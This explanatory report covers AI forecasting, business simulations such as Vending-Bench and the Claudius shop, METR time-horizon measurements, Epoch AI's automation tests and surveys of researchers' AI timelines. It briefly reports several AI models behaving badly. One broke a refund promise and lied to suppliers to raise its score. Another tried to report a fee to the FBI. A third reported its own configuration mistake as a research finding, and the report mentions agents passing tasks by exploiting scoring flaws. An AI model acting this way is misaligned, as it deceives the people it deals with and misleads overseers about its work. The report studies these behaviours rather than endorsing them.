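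Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, for the first time. The forecaster Robert de Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches because they are a less strict test than a direct comparison between teams.

A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains the change of mind. Language models lack the tacit feel for how things tend to go that people get from living. But de Neufville now thinks people often rely on that feel because a proper analysis would take too long. A model can do a week's research in half an hour, and one system read election results in Amharic, an Ethiopian language, to answer a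 single question. De Neufville works with Preseen, the company that built that system, and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the Metaculus results also support it.

Some of these forecasts are already close to business decisions. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) describes a test in which a system from the start-up Samaya beat Wall Street's estimates of company earnings in 40 of 50 cases. If the two were evenly matched and the cases independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 80,000. But analysts' estimates are fairly easy to beat, because companies often steer them towards a figure they expect to exceed, so a program could often win by guessing slightly higher.

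### From a forecast to a decision

The plumbing firm from earlier mainly needs conditional forecasts of how likely it is to grow next year if it buys the van and how likely if it doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such forecasts about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Researchers there expected gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they still thought AI systems were behind superforecasters at conditional forecasting, and they were preparing a new test.

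Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose 80% of busy plumbing firms grow, and 30% of quiet ones, whether or not they buy a van. Of 100 firms that buy one, 80 are busy and 20 are quiet, so the number that grow is

0.8 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 70

Of 100 firms that don't buy a van, 20 are busy and 80 are quiet, so 0.8 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 40 of them grow. A forecaster who says "70% if you buy, 40% if you don't" is right about both groups, but the van doesn't affect whether any firm grows, because firms that buy one are just more likely to have been busy already.

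One remedy is to make separate forecasts for busy and quiet firms, and for every other circumstance that might matter. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask a panel of people about, but an AI system could work through them. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but of no study of how well it works. Such a study is difficult because researchers can't rerun real events under different circumstances. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy computer game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. The game also allows the kind of unlimited practice that helped AlphaGo, but success in it may not carry over to a real economy.

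Making a decision also requires thinking of the options, whereas a tournament question comes with its possible answers and the rules for settling it. If the plumber asks only about buying a van, an accurate answer will not mention that hiring one by the day would be cheaper. De Neufville argues that a single probability is of little use to people making decisions, who also need to know what would change it and how the alternatives compare. AI systems could help here because they can answer hundreds of follow-up questions for little money. The results from ForecastBench and Metaculus don't show how good these systems are at thinking of the questions.

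People also still have to judge how much an outcome matters, as the plumbing firm did when a $30,000 loss would have closed it. Harford adds that people learn from working out a forecast together, and they miss that learning if they are only given a number.

### Running a shop

Running a business means making decisions repeatedly and living with the results. Vending-Bench, a simulation published in 2025 by the company Andon Labs, gives a language model $500 and a vending machine. The model has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But its results varied widely, and its worst run lost money. In another run, it tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime because the fee was still being charged after it had decided to close the business.

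A harder version, released in November 2025, covered a simulated year and included suppliers who overcharged or went out of business. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000.

The way Opus 4.6 made its money is also a problem. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and then chose not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers to get lower prices. The benchmark scores only the final balance, so these counted as good decisions. Few shop owners would agree, but the instructions left out everything else they care about.

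In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs also had a version of Claude, which they named Claudius, run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. It found unusual products when staff asked for them, but the shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15.

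In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models had better tools for tracking costs and customers, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of this to a procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, helped less because it usually approved requests for generous treatment. Both agents supported one employee's proposal to fix a price in advance for a large delivery of onions, until another employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures.

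## 2025 to 2026: longer tasks and work that is hard to check

Claudius had to run a shop for a month, but most tests give AI work that would take a person minutes or hours. The evaluation group METR tracks how quickly the tasks AI can complete are getting longer. In March 2025 it introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

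An AI's time horizon measures how hard a task it can manage, though people often mistake it for the length of time the AI can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in half an hour.

### How METR measures a time horizon

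METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the tasks range from looking up a fact to training a program that classifies data, and a typical task gets about four human attempts.

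METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average would. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long, rather than 2.5. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no reliable human times, often because too few people had succeeded.

Next, a model tries each task six times, with roughly the same instructions and tools the people had. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and staff look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

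Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's results. The curve gives the chance *P* that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*)))

A more capable model has a higher *a*, and *b* sets how fast success falls each time the task doubles in length. The chance is 50% when *a* − *b* log₂ *t* = 0, so the 50% horizon is

*t* = 2^(*a*/*b*)

If *a* is 3.6 and *b* is 0.6, the 50% horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. For an 80% chance of success, *a* − *b* log₂ *t* must equal ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. This lowers log₂ *t* by 1.39/0.6, or 2.31, and since 2^2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% one. This model would succeed on 80% of 13-minute tasks and 24% of four-hour ones.

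Some jobs need a success rate far above 80%. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. If the same curve held that far, this model's 99% horizon would be about 1/200 of its 50% horizon, or 19 seconds.

A model that succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length also often gets the same result each time it repeats a task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data had the same result every time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had a 50% chance of success.

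### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, and METR calculated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) updated these figures using 228 tasks instead of 170. On the larger set, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since the start of 2024.

The new set had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, so its estimates for the best models were imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an uncertainty range from just under 3 hours to just over 12. By May 2026 METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable because the tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best models.

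METR's November 2026 update added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached a horizon of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

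Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after the January update, had calculated the same yearly rate and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. The writer thought companies had been getting quick gains by spending more on reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, and that these gains would shrink once this training took up a sizeable part of their computing budgets. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

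### A month, then a year

A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month and 2,000 hours a year. If the trend continues from 27 hours, the time until models reach a month-long task is

3.6 × log₂(160/27) = 3.6 × 2.57 ≈ 9 months

and the time until they reach a year-long task is 3.6 × log₂(2,000/27), or about 22 months. Counting from November 2026, these dates are August 2027 and September 2028.

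The answer changes a lot if the older pace returns or if the work has to be right more often. The last row below uses the same curve as before, with *b* set to 0.6.

| Assumption | Months until 160 hours | Months until 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success, doubling every 3.6 months | 9 | 22 |
| 50% success, doubling every 7 months | 18 | 43 |
| 80% success, doubling every 3.6 months | 18 | 31 |

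Even in the first row, the model would have only a 50% chance of producing a usable result on a year's project. That chance applies only if the project resembles METR's tasks, which are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically.

It's unclear what a year-long task of that kind would be. Its steps would have to depend on one another, as when fixing one fault in a complicated system reveals the next. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Few year-long projects have such dependent steps and also produce a result that a program can mark. Timing people on them would also be impractical, because 50 tasks with two people on each would take 100 years of skilled work.

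### How well the trend stands up

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the straight line with a flexible one:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* − *β* *f*(log₂ *t*)

Here *α* is the AI's ability, *β* is a constant, and *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. The data determine the shape of *f*, which can be steep or flat in places but never falls.

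The curve relating task length to difficulty for AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To test this version, they divided the tasks into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Their curves predicted better than METR's on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so it makes little difference to the newest models.

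They accept that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn about longer tasks because nobody knows the shape of *f* beyond the roughly 30 hours that the data cover. If each doubling of length beyond 27 hours added twice as much difficulty as before, and AI ability kept growing at the same rate, the horizon would double every 7.2 months instead of 3.6. A month-long task would then be 18 months away. If *f* were flat beyond 27 hours, models that could do 27-hour tasks would soon do month-long ones.

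The time a task takes a person may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI in other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian point out that human time predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks but poorly on questions about videos. It also predicted success poorly in Mertens and colleagues' survey of ordinary written work, where success fell only slowly as tasks got longer.

The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend after allowing for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR had consistently timed people who were unusually fast or slow, by an amount typical of the differences between people.

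An error of that size would put the 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. But the exact horizon matters less to the forecast than the rate of growth. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast by only a little over four months, so AI would reach the month-long task in 5 to 14 months instead of 9.

METR leaves people who failed a task out of its task times, though they would often have taken the longest. Counting them raises the horizons by 28–47%. But METR thinks its times are probably longer than those of people who do similar work in their own jobs and already know the project.

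ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and horizons would be doubling faster than METR reports. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) adds that METR's two public sets of results have 155 tasks in common, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

These checks support the claim that AI is improving very quickly at METR's type of task, but they cannot show whether the same is true of people's day-to-day work.

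### Real work at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish figures on how well their models do on tasks from their own staff. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with METR's trend. The writer Ramez Naam used each model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate the horizon METR would give it. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times the horizon that OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's.

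Naam estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable models as of 1 September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that their figures were about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

One of the three replies Naam records is that the index may not be the best measure. This has some force, because METR's November figure was at most 27 hours at 50% success, which would be about 5.4 hours at 80% with *b* at 0.6. Naam's 26.7 hours therefore looks too high, though 5.4 hours is still 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

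Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data. Outsiders can't easily check this. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released comparable figures, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it.

The third reply is that some real tasks are impossible. An employee may ask a model to fix a fault that isn't there, or to use data that nobody collected. Suppose 15% of tasks of every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model then has to succeed on 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of the possible ones. On a curve with *b* at 0.6, that reduces the measured 80% horizon by another factor of five. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would have no 80% horizon.

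Differences in how people estimate time probably also explain some of the gap. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or an outside contractor could do in two hours. An engineer at OpenAI who expects a job to take two hours already knows the code, so a newcomer might need a whole day for the same job.

OpenAI's figures at lower reliability are more encouraging. Its models completed 46% of internal tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March 2026. That success rate implies a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, far below METR's 27 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI said its models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

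The rise from 23% to 46% is quite fast, though. It increases the log-odds of success by about 1.05, which with *b* at 0.6 equals 1.05/0.6, or 1.7 doublings of the horizon. If the rise took seven or eight months, the horizon doubled every four or five months, not much slower than METR's trend. Naam finds much slower growth between June and October at 80% success. Both findings could be right if the models are learning to do longer tasks while still making frequent mistakes on short ones.

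METR had similarly found that horizons for different kinds of work differed greatly in length but grew at similar rates. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites METR's finding that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, one that is 30 times shorter would reach the current length of the longer one in about 18 months. Naam's gap is therefore a strong argument against using the current horizon to measure office work, but a weaker argument against expecting AI to do long office tasks later.

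### Work without an answer key

All these figures depend on deciding whether an attempt succeeded. Software tests can do this in seconds, but they miss a lot. For example, a program can pass every test and still be so untidy that nobody wants to maintain it. METR found that its agents' results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

The November update therefore included judgment tasks, which no fixed rule can score quickly. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Newsroom America also reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

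Those two statements can both be true only if a design could reach the bar without being one METR would want to run. METR's ratings are more informative because they show a change over time. It is still striking that a model that beats professionals at many coding tasks produced "borderline" work.

People did better than models at another task, grading philosophical arguments. The grader has to recognise which objection matters. Everything the model needs is on the page, so missing information or clumsy tools cannot explain the gap.

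Judgment tasks are hard to measure by time horizon. One researcher may think of a good evaluation in ten minutes while another takes a month to produce a bad one, so the time taken is a poor measure of difficulty. There is also no obvious pass mark. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

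### Trying to automate Epoch AI

The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave them three tasks. The first was to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model with more than 40 adjustable settings. Claude Code produced a working page, but many of the page's predictions were wrong.

Ho also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from survey results, and gave it about 40 comments over two rounds. The article still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. Ho also asked agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, a tedious job that takes a person about two hours. One agent could not reliably copy and paste the text, and another copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

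Ho found writing the article easier than building the web page, but expected AI to master the web page first. Software has a clearer standard of success, and companies have more to gain from automating it. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Multiplying jobs by median pay gives about $226 billion a year for software and $25 billion for writing.

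By October Epoch had turned the experiment into a regular test. Staff listed what they would expect from a colleague on each task and scored the models against the list. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

Models that score 65% may have met only the easier requirements, so the score does not show that they can do 65% of the work. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

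A mistake by GPT-6 Astra shows why such work is hard to check. In a small experiment on other AI models, it set too low a token budget, the limit on how much text each model could produce, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An automatic test could easily have passed the experiment, because it ran and produced numbers. To catch the mistake, a researcher would have had to ask why so many answers were missing.

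In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from but still made a chart too crowded to read easily. Its basic charts had improved, though, and were usually acceptable on the first try, so Epoch dropped basic charts from the test and now partly automates them in its daily work.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models met the standard for an outside contractor when they analysed a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

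On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This matters for automation because a model that can't identify the better version can't fix its own work, however many attempts it makes.

Epoch is a small organisation whose staff both set the standard and marked the work, and they may be stricter than most employers. But their scores, like METR's judgment tasks and OpenAI's internal data, suggest that success on clean, checkable tasks overstates how much of a job a model can take over.

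### Why checkable tasks improve fastest

Much of the difference probably comes from how companies train the models. After a language model has learned to predict text, companies improve it with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

Suppose a model tries a programming problem eight times and two of its programs pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.25. One common method sets each attempt's influence on training by subtracting the average from its score, so each pass gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in the passing programs more likely and those in the failing programs less likely, without anyone having to explain what was good about the programs that passed.

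The method needs marks that are quick and cheap to produce, and accurate. A single computer running a one-minute test can mark more than 500,000 programs a year. A research project whose worth takes six months to judge produces only one mark in that time, and even that mark may reflect luck. Experts can grade the philosophical arguments quickly, but they may disagree.

Companies can train a model on ratings from people or another model instead of an automatic test, but the model then learns whatever earns a high rating. For example, a model trained on ratings from the overgenerous AI judge built for the Remote Labor Index could have learned to make attractive pictures of a bathroom without a usable design.

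Epoch AI found signs of this pattern when it examined whether AI progress had sped up. The three measures that showed a clear acceleration relied heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies had concentrated their training and computers can check the answers. A fourth, which tested models without outside tools, did not show the same acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before training methods changed.

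Some of what models learn from checkable tasks should help with other tasks. A model that has learned to look for errors in its code might also look for errors in a research plan. The improvement in METR's evaluation designs is consistent with this but does not prove it, because companies may also have trained the newer models on expert ratings of similar work.

A better test would compare two versions of the same model, one with extra training only on automatically marked maths and code. Experts would judge research plans from both without knowing which was which. If they preferred the extra-trained version's plans 70 times out of 100, that would be good evidence that the skill had carried over to research planning. To learn whether the plans were good enough to use, the experts would also need to compare them with their colleagues' plans and then carry some of them out. Each result would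 take months, which is also why companies find it hard to train models on this kind of work.

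## What experts predicted and what happened, 2016 to 2026

Most AI forecasts are for dates decades away, so nobody can check them yet. But AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers largely the same questions four times since 2016, and some of the dates the researchers predicted have now passed.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

In an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) set a fairly low bar. In 2012 and 2013, they asked four groups of experts about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They called this high-level machine intelligence. They also asked a smaller group of respondents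 when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and called this the full automation of labour.

In the spring of 2016 Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an event. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, uses the same method for the next two surveys. The dates below are the years in which the average chance reaches 50%.

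| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed for six years. In a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the predicted date was also 2060. The date then moved 13 years closer in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, probably mainly because ChatGPT came out during that time. AI Impacts also invited people from six conferences and journals in 2023 instead of two, but those from the added venues gave similar answers.

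The fourth round took place in December 2024. AI Impacts released the results in 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title describes the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023 took part, although it offered them $50 each. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia replied less often than others and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected it in 30 years, compared with 74 for those who had studied in North America. A balanced sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date. Grace recommends treating all these dates as rough estimates.

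### The order researchers expected in 2016

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower tasks and several occupations. The table shows when respondents saw a 50% chance that a machine could do some of them as well as people.

| Task or occupation | Expected | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Roughly on time. Pluribus beat professionals in 2019. |
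| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Late. |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Roughly on time, at least for common languages. |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | Late. |
| Write a school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | About three years early. |
| Drive a lorry | 2027 | Partly. Aurora began driverless freight runs on a Texas motorway in 2025. |
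| Work as a retail salesperson | 2031 | Not due. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper lost money at first, and people did the physical work. |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Not due. Models can write whole books, but sales also depend on publicity. |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | About 25 years early. |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Not due. A robot did part of a gallbladder removal on pig organs in 2025. |
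| Routinely choose and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | Partly. AI proves such theorems, but people usually choose them. |

Researchers expected a robot to fold laundry 28 years before a computer could match the best students in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, but the opposite happened. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best student had scored 90. By then robots could fold clothes, but slowly.

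In this table, the two tasks that are clearly late require hands, while the two that came early require only text or symbols. Moravec's paradox predicts that tasks requiring hands will be hard to automate, and the respondents must have known about it, so their optimism about robots is odd. Early results may have misled them. The LEGO question mentioned a 2016 experiment in which a robot had learned to join single large bricks, but assembling a whole set turned out to be very hard. As for the tasks that came early, nobody in 2016 had seen a program learn to write essays by predicting the next word of an enormous amount of text.

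Only 24 to 52 people answered each question about a task, so a difference of a few years between two tasks means little, but a gap of 28 years in the wrong direction is harder to attribute to chance. By 2023, the expected dates for 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey had moved later and 3 had moved earlier, even though the expected date for high-level machine intelligence had moved 14 years earlier.

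The 2016 respondents expected their own job, AI research, to be automated last, in 80 to 124 years depending on where they had studied. Yet in the same survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people within 45 years, which would include the tasks that make up AI research.

### Why one survey gave both 2047 and 2116

In 2023 the forecasts for the two main questions, one about tasks and one about occupations, were 69 years apart. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, since occupations are made up of tasks. For both questions, respondents were told to ignore work for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

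AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs. A framing effect is a difference in answers that comes from the wording of a question rather than from what people believe. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused this one, but they suggest several possible causes.

One is that only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain the whole gap only if the respondents were very pessimistic. The forecast for tasks reaches 80% in 2110. For the chance of a permanent halt to delay the 50% point until then, the chance *c* that research continues would have to satisfy

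0.8 × *c* = 0.5, so *c* = 0.625

The respondents would have needed to believe there was a 37.5% chance that AI research would stop permanently. Some may have believed this, but the average researcher at a machine-learning conference probably did not.

The order of the questions also differed. Before forecasting the full automation of labour, people had to consider lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Anyone who has just thought of a hard case, such as a priest or a kindergarten teacher, is likely to give a later date. The question about "every task" doesn't bring a particular person to mind. AI Impacts could test this by asking some people the same warm-up questions before the one about tasks. If their answers moved to around 2100, the order of the questions would explain most of the gap.

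A third possibility is that respondents see an occupation as more than a list of tasks. A bookkeeper who can delegate every task may still have to notice which one needs doing. If respondents had this in mind, the later date would reflect a real belief about how hard it is to combine tasks, and it would be the more relevant date for when AI could make decisions independently.

The surveys contain a second framing effect. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows how much this matters in the raw answers. Respondents asked when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of only 30%, and the median reached 50% only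 for the 40-year question.

### How averaging changes the date

The published dates also depend on how AI Impacts combines the answers. Suppose five people put the chance of full automation by 2080 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 90% and 99%. The mean is 39.4% and the median is 5%. AI Impacts used the mean, which gives the two highest answers a lot of influence.

The real answers were almost this divided. Adamczewski plotted the probability of full automation by 2080 and by 2100 from each respondent's curve, and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. A date such as 2116 therefore falls between the two groups' views, and few respondents would defend it.

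AI Impacts' method gives high-level machine intelligence a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110. For the full automation of labour, the 20% and 80% dates are 2051 and 2843. Adamczewski instead gave the two questions equal weight, treated them as one question about automating everything, and took the median. That gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than AI Impacts' headline date of 2047, although both come from the same survey answers.

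Adamczewski has moderate confidence in combining the questions but very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. Combining them hides a disagreement that nobody has explained, but reporting them separately lets writers pick one. Adamczewski looked at 20 academic works that cited the survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the earlier date, and the seventh gave both.

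### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people repeatedly. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about AGI, using a strict definition that requires a system to beat the 90th-percentile professional at a limited cost. Respondents first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Respondents then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it did. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, and their median date was 2047.

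The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Including it brings the chance of agreement by 2050 down to about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance if the panel does agree this century reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. This is approximate because it combines the medians of two different questions.

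The wording has also drawn criticism because the question is about what the panel will say rather than what will be true. In an earlier round, experts estimated what share of panellists would choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030. On average, they expected 23% to choose the "rapid" scenario. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), presented this figure as if it were the probability of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on an online forum, a blogger called titotal played an important part in getting the institute to correct the report.

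The two meanings can differ widely. Suppose everyone is certain that AI in 2030 will be moderately advanced and that 23 of every 100 panellists will exaggerate and call it rapid. The average answer would be 23%, even though nobody thinks rapid progress is possible.

The question about AGI is less vulnerable because it asks for the probability that a majority agrees, and a majority of well-informed people will often be right. But the answer still depends on who is on the panel and how quickly they change their minds. If a system met the definition in 2045 and the panel took five years to accept it, a forecast of 2045 would count as wrong. This is hard to avoid entirely, because somebody has to decide whether a system outperforms professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute could ask a second group to forecast a measurable result instead and compare the dates.

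It already does this for software. The panel forecast when an AI would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. All three dates may be too late. METR's 27-hour horizon of November 2026, at 50% success, corresponds to about 5.4 hours at 80% on the curve used earlier. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the time left until eight hours is

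3.6 × log₂(8 / 5.4) ≈ 2 months

which means early 2027. The 27 hours came from newer tasks than the ones the panel had in mind, so the date could be some way off, but it would have to be wrong by three years for the experts to be right.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of forecasts against results. He joined the panel in August 2025 and included his own forecasts in the comparison.

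| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
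| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Even *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion at that time.

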